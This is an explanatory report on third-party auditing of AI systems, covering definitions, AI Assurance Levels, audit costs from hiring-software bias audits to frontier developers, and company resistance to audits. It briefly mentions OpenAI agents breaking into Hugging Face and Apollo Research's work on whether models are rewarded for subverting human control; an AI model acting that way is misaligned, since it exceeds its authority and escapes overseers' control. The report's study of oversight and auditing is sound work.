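# Third-party auditing of AI systems: costs, company resistance and the institutions audits need

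## What a third-party AI audit is and who takes part

In a third-party AI audit, a body independent of a company systematically checks what the company says about its AI systems, or how it builds and runs them, against stated criteria. Accountants do comparable work on company accounts, and testing laboratories do it on electrical goods. The aim is to provide assurance, meaning justified confidence, to people who cannot check for themselves.

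AI auditing is a young practice. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Going pro* (2025), a report on turning AI assurance into a profession, describes the field as fragmented and its efforts as largely ad hoc. Demand for audits is growing faster than the field is maturing. SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic have agreed with the White House to hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026, as Stan reported in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (2026). Their pledges are voluntary and set no deadline for completing the audits. An Illinois law will soon require large developers to undergo audits.

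### Evaluation, verification, assessment and audit

People often use these four words interchangeably, but the difference matters because a company can truthfully report that outsiders "evaluated" its model even if nobody audited it. The definitions here follow *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), a proposal from researchers at AVERI, a nonprofit that promotes AI auditing, and more than twenty other organisations.

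An evaluation measures some property of a model, a system or the organisation behind it. For example, a team might give a model a set of hacking exercises and score the results. Verification checks whether a specific claim is true, such as a company's figure for the computing power it used in training. Assessment is the general term for either or both. An audit is a more demanding assessment, in which a qualified party examines an organisation's activities, records, technology and claims, and gives assurance that the information is accurate or that the organisation meets the applicable standards.

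An accurate evaluation can still mislead. A company may run a well-guarded public chatbot alongside an internal research model with far broader permissions, and a good score for the chatbot is no evidence about the research model. The result may also be out of date if the company relaxes a filter a week after the test. Brundage and colleagues call the mistake of treating one part as if it stood for the whole an abstraction error.

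Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) makes the same case from experience. Apollo, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, says that until recently outsiders often saw only the final version of a model, shortly before release. Some of the worst risks may arise earlier, while the company is using the model internally, and many depend on the company's monitoring and procedures as much as on the model. As an example of what a test of the final version could not have caught, Apollo gives the July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

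"Third-party" also needs defining. Stein, Gandhi and colleagues (2024), in *Public vs Private Bodies*, sort possible auditors into the developer's own staff, outsiders whom the developer selects or pays, and outsiders independent of it, such as public bodies, publicly appointed auditors and academics. A company's internal audit department may have some freedom from the product teams, but Brundage and colleagues do not count it as independent. Outsiders whom the developer selects or pays are the awkward case, because they are external but have an incentive to keep the developer as a client.

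Outside auditors also add only a limited amount to internal review, because independence does not make up for a poor test. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) credits outsiders with fewer conflicts of interest and a wider range of expertise, but warns that it remains very hard to build tests that reliably measure what assessors want to measure.

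### Four kinds of audit

A **bias audit** tests whether an automated decision tool treats demographic groups differently. These audits usually cover hiring software, and the Ada Lovelace Institute cites the work of BABL AI, a firm that conducts third-party audits of such tools. The auditor mainly compares how often the tool passes people from each group. If a screening tool passes 40 of every 100 men and 30 of every 100 women, the women's pass rate is three quarters of the men's, and someone must then decide whether that gap is acceptable. Because the audit only tests for differences between groups, a tool could pass and still be useless at picking good employees.

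**Certification of a management system** mainly examines a company's procedures rather than its product. A management system is the set of policies, roles and routines through which an organisation controls some part of its work. A certifier checks that these exist, meet a standard and operate in practice. This kind of certification is established in information security, where Brundage and colleagues note that certified organisations must maintain their controls continuously and correct weaknesses when conditions change. Good procedures make a bad product less likely, but certification does not measure the product itself.

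**Product assessment under EU law** takes place before a company puts a high-risk AI system on the market. The EU's AI Act requires a "conformity assessment", a check against the Act's requirements. For many high-risk uses, including the assessment of credit and benefits, the developer can carry out the check itself. Outside assessment applies to a smaller group, notably AI in medical devices that already need approval from a notified body, an organisation that a member state has designated to assess products before sale. Fortune (2026) is therefore too broad in describing the assessment as an external check, with loan underwriting, eligibility for social benefits and medical care as examples.

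**An audit of a frontier developer** examines a company that builds the most capable general-purpose models. In August 2026 Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, published a report on the risks of its own systems. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI, then compared the section on automating AI research with a private version and other non-public data. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risks from Anthropic's mid-July models were low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

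This is recognisably an audit because an outsider used confidential evidence to check a claim and published a verdict that differs from the company's own. The review was part of a larger study. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, where they held about fifteen interviews and went through internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and the use of AI.

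### The people involved

The auditee is the company being audited. The people in it know different things and have different things to lose, so an auditor has to work out whom to ask. To help with this, *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (2026) provides a matrix of who is responsible for what at each stage of a system's life, interview questions for each of those people, and a template for the final report.

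An AI auditor may be a nonprofit, a specialist firm, an accounting firm or a public body, and several of these often work together on one audit. Few organisations understand biological weapons, network security and corporate governance equally well, so Brundage and colleagues expect a lead auditor to hire specialists and take responsibility for the whole audit. Stein and colleagues divide the work into developing the audit, collecting the evidence and judging it, and different bodies can do each part. In American aviation, public bodies are heavily involved at every stage. For the security of radio devices, private auditors collect and judge the evidence, and public bodies judge only the auditors.

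Few organisations do this work for frontier developers, and the same names recur. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026) names four that will work inside the company: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes Apollo's part as a team of six working for four months. The team will examine whether training rewards models for subverting human control, whether tests can elicit such behaviour, whether it occurs in internal use, and whether anyone could detect the reasoning behind it. Apollo calls this work evaluation, which fits because it covers the behaviour of models and largely leaves out the company's governance.

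The auditee often pays for the audit, as in financial auditing, but it does not have to. METR took no money from Anthropic for its 2026 study and accepted only free use of the company's models.

The last group is the people who rely on the report: the auditee's board, its customers, investors and insurers, regulators, and members of the public who may never have bought anything from it. Brundage and colleagues propose giving the full report to the board, executives and in some cases regulators, and a redacted or summarised version to everyone else. These versions can differ greatly. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the ground that it could help other developers move faster. Outside readers therefore had to take much of the support for the conclusions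 on trust.

### The information gap

A hospital that wants an AI model to draft letters to patients can test the model and count its mistakes. But its staff cannot find out whether the developer's safety team signed off early to meet a launch date, whether anyone could steal the model, or whether the version they tested is the one they will get next month. An insurer asked to cover the hospital knows even less, and some insurers have responded by excluding all AI-related harm.

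The developer knows much more about its model than outsiders do, and it gains from sounding safe. Economists call the resulting problem adverse selection. Suppose one company spends heavily on safety while its rival spends little and makes the same claims. Buyers who cannot tell the two apart will not pay extra for the safer model, so the careful company's extra spending puts it at a competitive disadvantage. An audit is supposed to reverse this by making the company's safety work visible.

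A third-party auditor can examine a company's confidential material and publish a conclusion, roughly as financial auditors do. This is appealing because requiring companies to publish everything would reveal some legitimate trade secrets and some details that would help attackers get around safeguards. Much of the material also means little without expert interpretation, and developers run some systems internally that customers never use.

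A developer may also sincerely misjudge its own systems, since close-knit teams tend to talk themselves out of doubts. Stein and colleagues stress that developers of advanced AI could severely harm third parties who never agreed to bear that risk. A buyer and a seller could both be content with a model that endangers everyone else, so governments have a reason to take an interest even where customers do not.

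Brundage and colleagues point to testing by the British and American governments' AI institutes, which found safety problems that developers then fixed before release. This is direct evidence that outsiders catch problems insiders miss. The claim that audits will reward safer companies in the market is more speculative and relies on analogy. The example of Underwriters Laboratories shows that companies will pay for certification when customers avoid uncertified goods, but the collapse of Enron, the American energy company, showed how badly auditors can fail when they depend on a few large clients. Several of the paper's authors also work for organisations that carry out AI assessments and would gain from more demand for them.

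### The AI Assurance Levels

Audits differ widely in how much confidence they justify. Accountants distinguish "limited" from "reasonable" assurance, and honest error from deliberate fraud. Brundage and colleagues apply both distinctions to frontier AI developers in a scale of four AI Assurance Levels (AALs). At higher levels, the auditor relies less on the company's word and the audit costs more.

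| Level | Duration | Evidence used | Can detect | Cannot detect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited assurance | A few weeks to a few months | Queries to several versions of a model, with safety filters on and off; some internal documents and interviews; the company's written statements | Dangerous capabilities that standard tests bring out; glaring gaps between policies and documents; basic failures of safeguards | Capabilities that take skill to bring out; gaps between documents and practice; undisclosed systems; any deliberate concealment |
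| AAL-2, moderate assurance | Months at least | Partial access to model internals; samples of training and testing logs; records of computing use and decisions; interviews across departments; repeats of some internal tests | Negligence; gaps between policy and practice in the areas examined; cherry-picked results; basic security failures | Problems in areas outside the sample; undisclosed training runs; long-running concealment; sophisticated fraud |
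| AAL-3, high assurance | Several years | Full access to all models; training data; detailed accounts of computing use; continuous monitoring; authority to examine any system or decision | Most concealment and corner-cutting; undisclosed major training runs; changes that invalidate earlier findings | Extremely sophisticated deception, such as tampering with the monitoring itself; compromised hardware supply chains |
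| AAL-4, very high assurance | Continuous | Tamper-evident logs; checks on the hardware; short-notice inspections; several independent audit teams | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden training runs and secret systems without safeguards | Wholly new methods of evasion; unknown flaws in well-studied cryptography |

For example, suppose a company says it has trained no undisclosed models. At AAL-1, the auditor accepts the statement. At AAL-2, the auditor examines some records of computing use but could still miss a hidden training run. At AAL-3, the auditor accounts for the company's computing power closely enough to notice a large hidden run. Only at AAL-4 could someone who expects the company to cheat rely on the answer, which is why the paper links that level to arms control and a possible agreement between the United States and China.

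In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues judged that AAL-1 was already achievable and proposed it as the minimum for all frontier AI. They expected AAL-2 to become feasible by early to mid-2026, given investment in protecting trade secrets and standardising methods, and proposed it as the near-term goal for the most advanced companies. They judged that AAL-3 and AAL-4 were not yet feasible but might become so in early and late 2027 respectively, assuming large investments began soon. They called both dates uncertain.

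The paper acknowledges that work at AAL-1, the lowest level, would not qualify as an audit under some other industries' standards. It lists an earlier METR review of an Anthropic risk report among the first examples of AAL-1 work. METR's autumn 2026 study seems to fall between AAL-1 and AAL-2. It used interviews and internal data, as AAL-2 work does, but it examined only the pace of AI research, while AAL-2 calls for a broader look at company practice.

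Any of these verdicts can also go out of date. Brundage and colleagues warn that a conclusion may become misleading within days or weeks as a company changes its systems. Krywko also reports, in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, that AI systems are evolving faster than the techniques for evaluating them.

Three constraints limit how far up this scale audits can go. Audits cost money and take scarce expert time. Companies control the access auditors need and have reasons to withhold it. Most of the institutions that would accredit auditors, inspect their work and enforce requirements for companies to be audited do not yet exist.

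## Setting the scope and estimating the cost

An employer in New York can buy an audit of its hiring software for about $2,000, while a deep audit of a frontier developer could cost several million dollars a year. The prices differ so much because the New York auditor compares how often the software passes applicants from different groups, whereas several teams would monitor the frontier developer's models, computers and decisions all year round. Anyone drawing up a budget therefore has to decide what the auditor will examine, how closely and how often before asking for a price.

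The auditor's fee is only part of the cost. The company has to make its own staff available and give the auditors somewhere secure to work. It may also have to fix the problems they find, and it may lose sales if the audit delays a release.

### What the company pays for

A small audit of hiring software sold by the start-up pymetrics is unusually well documented. The software screened job applicants by having them play short online games. In 2020 pymetrics hired computer scientists at Northeastern University in Boston to check whether the software met the fairness standard the company advertised. *Building and Auditing Fair Algorithms* (Wilson, Ghosh and colleagues, 2021) describes how the two sides arranged the work, and the lead auditor, Christo Wilson, put the contract online.

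In its contract with Northeastern University, pymetrics agreed to pay $104,465 in three almost equal instalments for a project running from late March to the end of July 2020. The audit took about three months, according to HR Brew (2022). The team included graduate students, so a commercial firm paying specialists' salaries might well have charged more.

The fee did not include computing power, which pymetrics paid for separately. That probably cost little, because the company's models were tiny by current standards. Each learned from the game results of perhaps 50 to 100 successful employees. Computing costs much more in an audit of a frontier model, because auditors may run long series of tests on several versions of the model, with safety filters on and off, and then repeat some of them to check the results.

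The fee also didn't cover the time of pymetrics' own staff. They spent a day introducing the auditors to the company and its tools, removed clients' names from the records of seven completed projects, helped the auditors run the code and found extra data on request. At the end, one employee built and launched a model while the auditors watched. Nobody published a count of these hours. A general-purpose model requires more staff time. The Future Society's *EU AI Act Compliance Analysis* (2023) assumed that a developer would need five people working full time for three months to bring one model into line with a draft of the EU rules, although their work would include technical documentation, quality management and dealing with outside evaluators.

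Secure facilities cost little in the pymetrics audit. The auditors worked inside an isolated virtual machine, a simulated computer on Amazon's cloud service, and agreed not to take code or data out of it. A frontier developer has more to protect. Brundage and colleagues suggest giving auditors monitored laptops, having them work on the company's premises, or building test environments that protect the model from the auditors and prevent the company from watching the tests. Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute have tried one such environment, but only on small systems that were not in commercial use, so the cost of running one for a full-sized model is still largely guesswork.

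A budget should also include money for repairs. The Northeastern team agreed to give pymetrics 30 days to fix any problem before discussing it publicly. The software passed, so the case doesn't show what repairs might have cost. The Future Society cautiously assumed that the model would fail its first outside evaluation and that the developer would have to pay for a second.

The hardest cost to estimate is the risk from what an audit discloses. *Algorithm Audits* explains that Wilson had to promise not to work for a competitor before pymetrics would show the auditors its source code. The contract also capped the university's liability at its fee of $104,465, so pymetrics could have recovered no more than that from the university even if a leak had cost the company $5 million. Brundage and colleagues mention a further worry among frontier developers, that a few auditors may serve several competing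 companies and knowledge could pass from one to another. An accurate report can be costly too. Employers in New York have to publish their results, and a poor result could help a rejected applicant sue.

### Choosing the scope

An audit's fee is hard to judge without knowing which questions the auditor was paid to answer. The pymetrics audit covered five, all about the company's fairness promises. A central promise was that its models complied with the "four-fifths rule", a rule of thumb that US regulators use to spot possible discrimination. Under this rule, a selection process deserves a closer look if one group's pass rate is less than 80% of the most successful group's. The auditors checked whether the company's code applied the rule correctly and whether the models used race or gender directly. They tried to get a biased model past the checks by feeding in distorted data. They also examined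 the safeguards against staff mistakes and the assumptions the company made when preparing its data.

Wilson and colleagues also state what they left out. They did not examine whether the games measured anything relevant to job performance. They accepted the four-fifths rule as the standard and did not look at groups defined by more than one characteristic, such as Black women. They also left aside the company's yearly tests of models already in use. Some of these exclusions kept the cost down. For instance, the team members were computer scientists and would have needed occupational psychologists to judge the games.

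Later research showed how much can lie outside an audit's scope. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) analysed pymetrics' records of about 4.2 million applications to 1,746 positions between 2018 and 2022. Across all positions, the software recommended 52.5% of Black applicants and 58.3% of white applicants, a ratio of 0.90, which is above the threshold of 0.8. Because US guidelines judge discrimination job by job, the researchers also calculated the ratio separately for each of the 772 positions with enough data on Black applicants. In 17.6% of these positions, the ratio was below 0.8 and the gap was statistically significant. The figure was still 10.6% after a correction for the failures expected by chance when running hundreds of tests.

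The overall figure can hide the problem. Suppose 100 Black and 100 white applicants apply for each of two jobs. For the first job, the software passes 40 of the Black applicants and 60 of the white ones, a ratio of 0.67. For the second, it passes 60 of the Black applicants and 50 of the white ones. Over both jobs, it passes 100 Black and 110 white applicants, a ratio of 0.91. An auditor who pools the data will report no problem, although Black applicants for the first job fared much worse than white ones.

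The 2020 auditors may still have been right. They examined the test that pymetrics ran before launching a model, which used a specially balanced group of past players. Bommasani and colleagues studied the people who actually applied, and a model that passes the pre-launch test can still fail when tested on those applicants.

A better scope need not cost much more. Once an auditor has the records of real applicants, dividing them by position adds little cost, while bringing in psychologists to assess the games would add far more. For each proposed exclusion, a company or regulator can ask what it would cost to include and what leaving it out might conceal. A lack of data can limit an audit more than a lack of money. When an employer in New York has too few applicants for a meaningful result, the auditor may use records from other employers, according to CFO (2023). This makes an audit possible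 but brings back the problem of pooling.

### Depth and frequency

Deeper audits cost more mainly because they need more skilled labour. Stein and colleagues say an audit is more demanding when it intrudes further into the company, involves more sensitive information or requires rarer skills. In their account of model testing, specialists first choose or build the tests, which may require someone who understands both language models and, say, biological weapons. Engineers then prepare the data and connect the testing software to the model. Finally, the auditors interpret the results, decide whether they need more tests and write the report. They can reuse the test software on the next model, but they have to run it and interpret the results again.

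Higher AI Assurance Levels (AALs) add work at every stage. One small team can do an AAL-1 audit. At AAL-2, the auditors must also check that the model they examined is the one customers use, and they may need subcontractors for security or biology. An AAL-3 audit requires several audit organisations.

How often auditors check a company matters as much as how deeply they look, because AI companies keep changing their products. Brundage and colleagues recommend timing each check according to how fast its subject changes. An auditor might examine governance and security once or twice a year, review training runs, releases and serious incidents as they happen, and use automated monitoring for things that can change from day to day, such as safety filter settings.

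A developer that treats an audit as a single purchase will underestimate the cost. Suppose it releases six major updates a year and commissions a separate AAL-1 audit of each. At the $300,000–600,000 per audit that Brundage and colleagues estimate, it would spend $1.8–3.6 million a year. The later audits should be cheaper, since the auditors will already have their tests and access. Even so, a company that updates its models often could spend about as much on repeated shallow audits as on continuous, deeper oversight, which Brundage and colleagues put at several million dollars a year.

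Hiring software has the same problem on a smaller scale. New York requires a new audit every year, and one seller of audits tells customers they also need one after any significant change to the tool. Unchanged software also needs rechecking. HR Dive quotes the argument that employers should repeat such checks regularly because the work may be changing faster than the algorithm.

### Published prices and how far to trust them

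Brundage and colleagues give the main published figures for frontier developers: about $300,000–600,000 for an AAL-1 audit, $1 million or more for AAL-2, and several million dollars a year for AAL-3 or AAL-4. They describe these as loose estimates with "very high uncertainty" and do not calculate them from salaries and hours.

Two recent projects allow a rough check of the published cost estimates. METR's autumn 2026 study of Anthropic took the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff for eleven weeks, or slightly more than half a year of one person's work. Apollo Research's project at OpenAI involves six people for four months, or two years of one person's work. Assuming a specialist costs $400,000 a year including overheads, the labour comes to about $210,000 for METR's study and $800,000 for Apollo's project. METR's figure is below the AAL-1 range, which is unsurprising because the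 study was limited to a narrow question. Apollo's falls between the AAL-1 and AAL-2 estimates. The published estimates therefore seem about the right size, at least for the two lower levels.

The prices here for New York bias audits come from companies that sell the audits. Langley (2026), in *How much does a NYC bias audit cost?*, gives a starting price of $1,500–2,000 for a single tool and says large firms often charge low to middle five figures for complex work. Langley works for AI Audits USA, whose price list, *Transparent flat-fee pricing*, charges $1,950 a year to audit one tool and $3,950 for two or three. Another seller, SOMA, charges $9,000 for an audit that takes 21 days and includes publishing the results. Langley says most firms do not advertise a price, so the typical customer may pay more than these lists suggest.

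The pymetrics audit cost more than fifty times as much as the cheapest of these offers, but both prices may be reasonable because the work differs in scope. The New York rules require the auditor to calculate pass rates and the ratios between them. The Northeastern team also read the source code, tried to defeat the safeguards and studied how employees checked one another's work.

The best-known European figures are easier to misread, because they cover much more than an audit. When the European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, it published a cost study led by the Centre for European Policy Studies (CEPS), a think tank in Brussels. *Study to Support an Impact Assessment of Regulatory Requirements for Artificial Intelligence* (Renda, Arroyo and colleagues, 2021) covers the costs of both meeting the Act's requirements and certification. DataGuidance, a legal news service, summarized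 the result as a compliance cost of 17% of total investment in AI. That figure would be far too high an estimate for the price of an audit.

The Center for Data Innovation, another think tank, soon used the study's figures to argue that a small business could expect to pay up to €400,000 for one high-risk product that needed a quality management system. CEPS (2021) objected that this misused its numbers. It had estimated €193,000–330,000 to set up a system from scratch and €71,400 a year to maintain it. Only a company with no such system would pay the full amount, later products would cost less, and the requirement applied only to providers of high-risk AI.

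The think tank's analyst, Ben Mueller, defended including the cost of quality management systems. ITIF's *The Fight to Define When AI Is 'High Risk'* (2021) also includes the view of Commission staff, who had left this cost out of the official assessment. They argued that counting it would be "misleading" because most companies making AI already had such systems.

Both sides were partly right. The top of the CEPS range plus one year's maintenance comes to €401,400, so a company starting from nothing could face a bill of €400,000, but that is a worst case and a poor guide to what most companies would pay. The Commission's assumption is least convincing for young software companies, which may never have needed formal quality management before and for which the cost matters most.

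Intellera's *The AI Act* (2022) criticises the official method for treating compliance costs as a fixed proportion of the value of the AI market, and for not distinguishing between companies that build AI and companies that use it. This hides the effect of fixed costs, since a quality management system does not cost half as much for a company with half the sales. Intellera instead modelled a firm with 150 employees and revenue of €23.2 million. Setting up a new system at CEPS's prices would cost the firm 0.8–1.4% of a year's revenue, or roughly 6–10% of its annual spending on AI research and development. Maintenance would cost another 0.3% of revenue each year.

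More direct prices for outside assessment under the AI Act are starting to appear. The certification company BSI (2025) lists an hourly rate of €545, so one assessor would cost €21,800 for a 40-hour week. It also lists a €1,088 fee for each reissued certificate, for example when the scope changes. These are advance prices, as BSI's *AI Notified Body Fees for Conformity Assessment Activities* states that the company is still working towards designation as a notified body for AI.

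The Future Society estimated that complying with the draft EU rules, including outside evaluation, would cost 0.07–1.34% of the capital cost of building a general-purpose model. It used deliberately cautious assumptions, with salaries at San Francisco levels. But this percentage is not comparable with a share of revenue, and a company could easily make an audit look cheap or expensive by choosing one measure or the other.

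### Large developers and small vendors

The table applies the fees above to two imaginary companies, a frontier developer with annual revenue of $500 million and a hiring-software vendor with $2 million.

| Audit | Fee | Share of $500 million | Share of $2 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York bias audit, lowest listed price | $1,950 | 0.0004% | 0.1% |
| New York bias audit, SOMA | $9,000 | 0.002% | 0.45% |
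| pymetrics audit | $104,465 | 0.02% | 5.2% |
| AAL-1 | $300,000–600,000 | 0.06–0.12% | 15–30% |
| AAL-2 | $1 million | 0.2% | 50% |

The table suggests that the burden of an audit fee depends on the depth of the audit as well as the size of the company. The cheapest bias audit would take about the same share of the vendor's revenue as an AAL-1 audit would take of the developer's, and neither share looks prohibitive. The fee becomes a serious obstacle when a small company needs a deep audit. An examination like the one at pymetrics would cost the vendor about 5% of its revenue, which could be its whole profit for the year.

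Small companies do sometimes choose to pay for an audit. pymetrics was a start-up when it commissioned one, and it planned to distribute the report to its clients. Because the company marketed its product as fair, part of the fee was in effect a marketing expense. A vendor that has to buy an audit and gains no customers from it is worse off.

For the cheapest audits, the company's own work may cost more than the auditor's. If an engineer and a lawyer each spend two weeks finding data, answering questions and preparing the results for publication, at $3,000 a week each, their time costs $12,000, or about six times the lowest listed fee. The data needed for the audit may not exist. Courtney Stieber, an employment lawyer, told CFO that employers deliberately avoid gathering information on applicants' race or other protected characteristics to make sure they do not discriminate. Shea Brown, the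 head of the audit firm BABL AI, said that small employers would have too little data for a real audit and should push the task on to the software vendor. The vendor can then buy one audit covering many customers, as long as each employer that relies on it has contributed data.

Columbia News Service's *City’s Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* (2024) reports that some employers avoided the problem by giving up the software, even though the city was not enforcing the law. The fee alone is unlikely to explain this, unless audits cost far more then than the prices listed in 2026. Employers were unsure which tools the law covered, and any that commissioned an audit had to publish the results. Disclosure can therefore put off ordinary employers as well as frontier developers.

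Delay can easily cost the frontier developer more than the audit. If a new model would raise its annual revenue by 20%, or $100 million, each week of delay would postpone about $1.9 million in revenue, nearly twice the fee for a $1 million AAL-2 audit. A 30-day wait for repairs, the period the Northeastern team gave pymetrics, would postpone about $8.2 million. The loss of profit would be smaller, because the company would also avoid the cost of serving customers during that time, and some of them would buy later. The loss could be larger if a competitor released a similar model first.

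Much of this delay is avoidable. Auditors can begin with earlier versions of the model and use the final weeks to check what has changed. They can review governance and security on a separate schedule that doesn't hold up a release. A developer that brings auditors in only two weeks before launch will face a costly delay, whatever the auditors charge. If the audit finds a dangerous fault, however, the delay to fix it is worthwhile, and the developer should attribute that delay to the fault rather than the audit.

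There is no comparable estimate for the cost of disclosure. Brundage and colleagues report that at least two frontier companies have already had research secrets stolen, and every auditor with access adds another possible route for a leak. The damage could range from nothing to the loss of a technical lead worth far more than the developer's whole audit budget. This is a good reason to spend money on secure facilities but a weaker reason to refuse an audit, because the company can often reduce the risk by controlling how auditors see the material.

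### Will audits become cheaper?

Automation has already made the simplest audits cheap. Once the data are in order, a computer can calculate and compare pass rates almost instantly, and pymetrics released its own software for this for free. A seller of $1,950 audits is presumably charging mainly for handling the data, checking the result and vouching for it.

Software could also take over a good deal of the work in frontier audits, such as running standard tests, searching logs and watching for changes in a model's behaviour. Brundage and colleagues expect automation to reduce costs over time, and note that auditors can spread the initial expense of building their tools over many audits. But they add that it may make sense to use more computing power to examine AI systems as they become more dangerous, which could cancel out the saving. Cheaper tests also encourage auditors to run more of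 them, so a developer's annual bill could rise even if each test costs less.

Some work is deliberately slow. Before pymetrics launched a model, one data scientist had to complete a checklist of more than 100 questions, and a second reviewed the answers. Wilson and colleagues observe that the company could have automated much of this. It kept the process manual because answering the questions forced employees to explain what they had done. An auditor's interviews serve a similar purpose. Software can summarise a company's safety policy in seconds, but someone still has to find out whether staff follow it and take responsibility for the conclusion.

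If costs stay high, audit requirements could protect the largest companies from competition. A $300,000 AAL-1 audit is 0.06% of revenue for a company earning $500 million and 3% for one earning $10 million. Established companies have a further advantage because, as CEPS points out, a quality management system costs less to extend to a second product than to set up for the first. A company with ten products can spread the expense over all of them, while a newcomer has to recover it from one.

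It makes more sense to vary the depth of an audit with the harm an error could cause than to exempt small companies, because a company with few employees and little revenue could still release a model that helps people carry out cyberattacks. Brundage and colleagues accept lower assurance levels where mistakes would be less serious. Stein and colleagues add that low cost matters most in industries with many competing firms. Where a few large companies dominate, as in frontier AI, regulators can put quality first.

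A small company with a dangerous product needs a deep audit but cannot easily pay for one. Shared test software or a subsidy would lower its bill by moving part of the cost to someone else, without requiring the auditor to examine less.

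## Recognising how companies resist an audit

Costanza-Chock, Raji and Buolamwini found in *Who Audits the Auditors?* (2022) that AI auditors rank cost and the unwillingness of many companies to be audited as the two biggest barriers to their work. An unwilling company can still agree to an audit and then leave the auditor too little time or access to find much. Each restriction may look like ordinary caution, so the auditor has to work out which ones the company really needs.

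### Why companies resist

Companies have good reasons to protect trade secrets and security. As Brundage and colleagues note, developers already withhold details of how someone might use their models to make chemical or biological weapons, because they could help an attacker. But companies also routinely show sensitive material to financial auditors, possible buyers and the specialists they hire to break into their own networks. A company that cites secrecy therefore has grounds to control how an auditor sees such material, but rarely to refuse access.

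When a company refuses access because it fears a leak, an auditor can test this objection by offering a safer arrangement, such as reading a document on the company's premises. A company that fears a leak will usually accept the offer or suggest another. If it rejects every arrangement, or already shares the same material with ordinary contractors, it is probably worried about something else.

Some companies resist audits because they fear creating evidence for a lawsuit. Liz O'Sullivan, who ran the audit firm Parity, told Costanza-Chock and colleagues that many legal teams think they have some protection if they don't know how much their models discriminate. Meredith Whittaker of the AI Now Institute, a research group, said lawyers blocked even internal audits to preserve "plausible deniability". This may be sound legal advice, since proof that a company knew about a fault would help anyone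 who sued over it. It is still a poor reason to avoid an audit, because the people suing would be those the fault had harmed. A company can fairly withhold its lawyers' confidential advice, since an auditor seldom needs it to find out how a system behaves. A request to deliver the worst findings only by phone would be a bad sign, because it suggests the company wants no written record of them.

Fear of bad publicity is partly legitimate too. A company should have a chance to correct factual errors and repair a dangerous flaw before it becomes public. OpenAI's principles for outside assessors include time to fix problems before publication, as Constantin reported in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (2026). The auditor can ask whether the waiting period has a fixed end and whether it also applies to favourable results. If a company announces favourable results immediately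 but delays unfavourable ones for three months, it is protecting its reputation.

Release deadlines are a real constraint, since a late launch can cost more than the audit. But the auditor should check when the company planned the launch and when it asked for the audit. If it had planned the launch for months but called the auditor only two weeks beforehand, it created much of the problem itself.

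Finally, a company may complain that paying for audits puts it at a disadvantage when its rivals don't. Sasha Costanza-Chock described the same disadvantage in Marketplace's *Algorithms can be biased could auditors lend a hand*. The complaint is fair, but it is a reason to audit the rivals too, and it is more believable from a company that supports a law requiring audits for everyone.

### What resistance looks like

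Most forms of resistance have an innocent explanation, which the auditor should rule out before accusing anyone.

| Form | Visible sign | Possible innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal | The company declines or never answers | It has already agreed to a similar audit by someone else |
| Delay | Access slips repeatedly, with a new reason each time | The few people who understand the system are handling an emergency |
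| Narrow scope | The contract omits the systems most likely to cause harm | This is a first trial, with a date for extending it |
| Short test window | Auditors get the model days before launch | The developer had to change the model at the last minute |
| Low usage limits | Auditors cannot run all their planned tests | Computing power is short for customers as well |
| Too many documents | Thousands of files arrive without an index | The company keeps poor records |
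| Too few interviews | Managers choose the interviewees or sit in | Some staff work on unrelated secrets |
| Strict confidentiality | The auditor cannot publish a conclusion or mention what is missing | A specific detail would help attackers |
| Audit as publicity | The press release claims more than the report supports | The marketing team misread the report |

Short test windows and low usage limits hinder auditors most when they are looking for rare failures. Suppose a model does something dangerous once in every 10,000 conversations, and the company lets the auditors run 50 conversations an hour. Working day and night for a week, they can run 8,400, which gives them a 57% chance of seeing the failure. For a 95% chance, they need about 30,000 conversations, which would take 25 days. So the company could give the auditors full access to the right model for a week and still leave them with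 little better than even odds of finding the problem. Auditors should do this calculation before they agree to the limits, and publish the result if the company won't relax those limits.

A company can appear cooperative while obstructing an audit by handing over more documents than the auditor can read. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, told Krywko that giving an auditor a million documents "has exactly the same effect" as giving them nothing. In Chiodo's view, auditors mainly need access to people. An employee can quickly identify the few files that matter, and may also mention things that were never written down.

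Narrow scope is harder to judge, because every audit leaves something out. In September 2026 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised outside evaluators "employee-like access". The programme OpenAI announced in November is more limited, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, said that only two of the four organisations taking part seemed able to talk to employees, and that none could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for this kind of work and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

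METR will examine only one training run in the first phase of its alignment assessment, but the run is OpenAI's largest of its kind and METR will choose what to look for in it. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the programme, which OpenAI adopted voluntarily, but says it falls short of Altman's promise, and both judgements seem right. The next round should show whether the limits were a cautious start, because a company learning to work with auditors should widen the scope if the first group causes no leaks.

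Confidentiality terms can hide a company's resistance to an audit. *Outsider Oversight* (2022), a paper on designing a system of third-party audits, warns that a company with a nondisclosure agreement can choose which findings to share. Apollo Research has agreed not to publish what OpenAI employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it some other way. But if OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo may say so and explain how that limits its conclusions, so that readers at least know information is missing.

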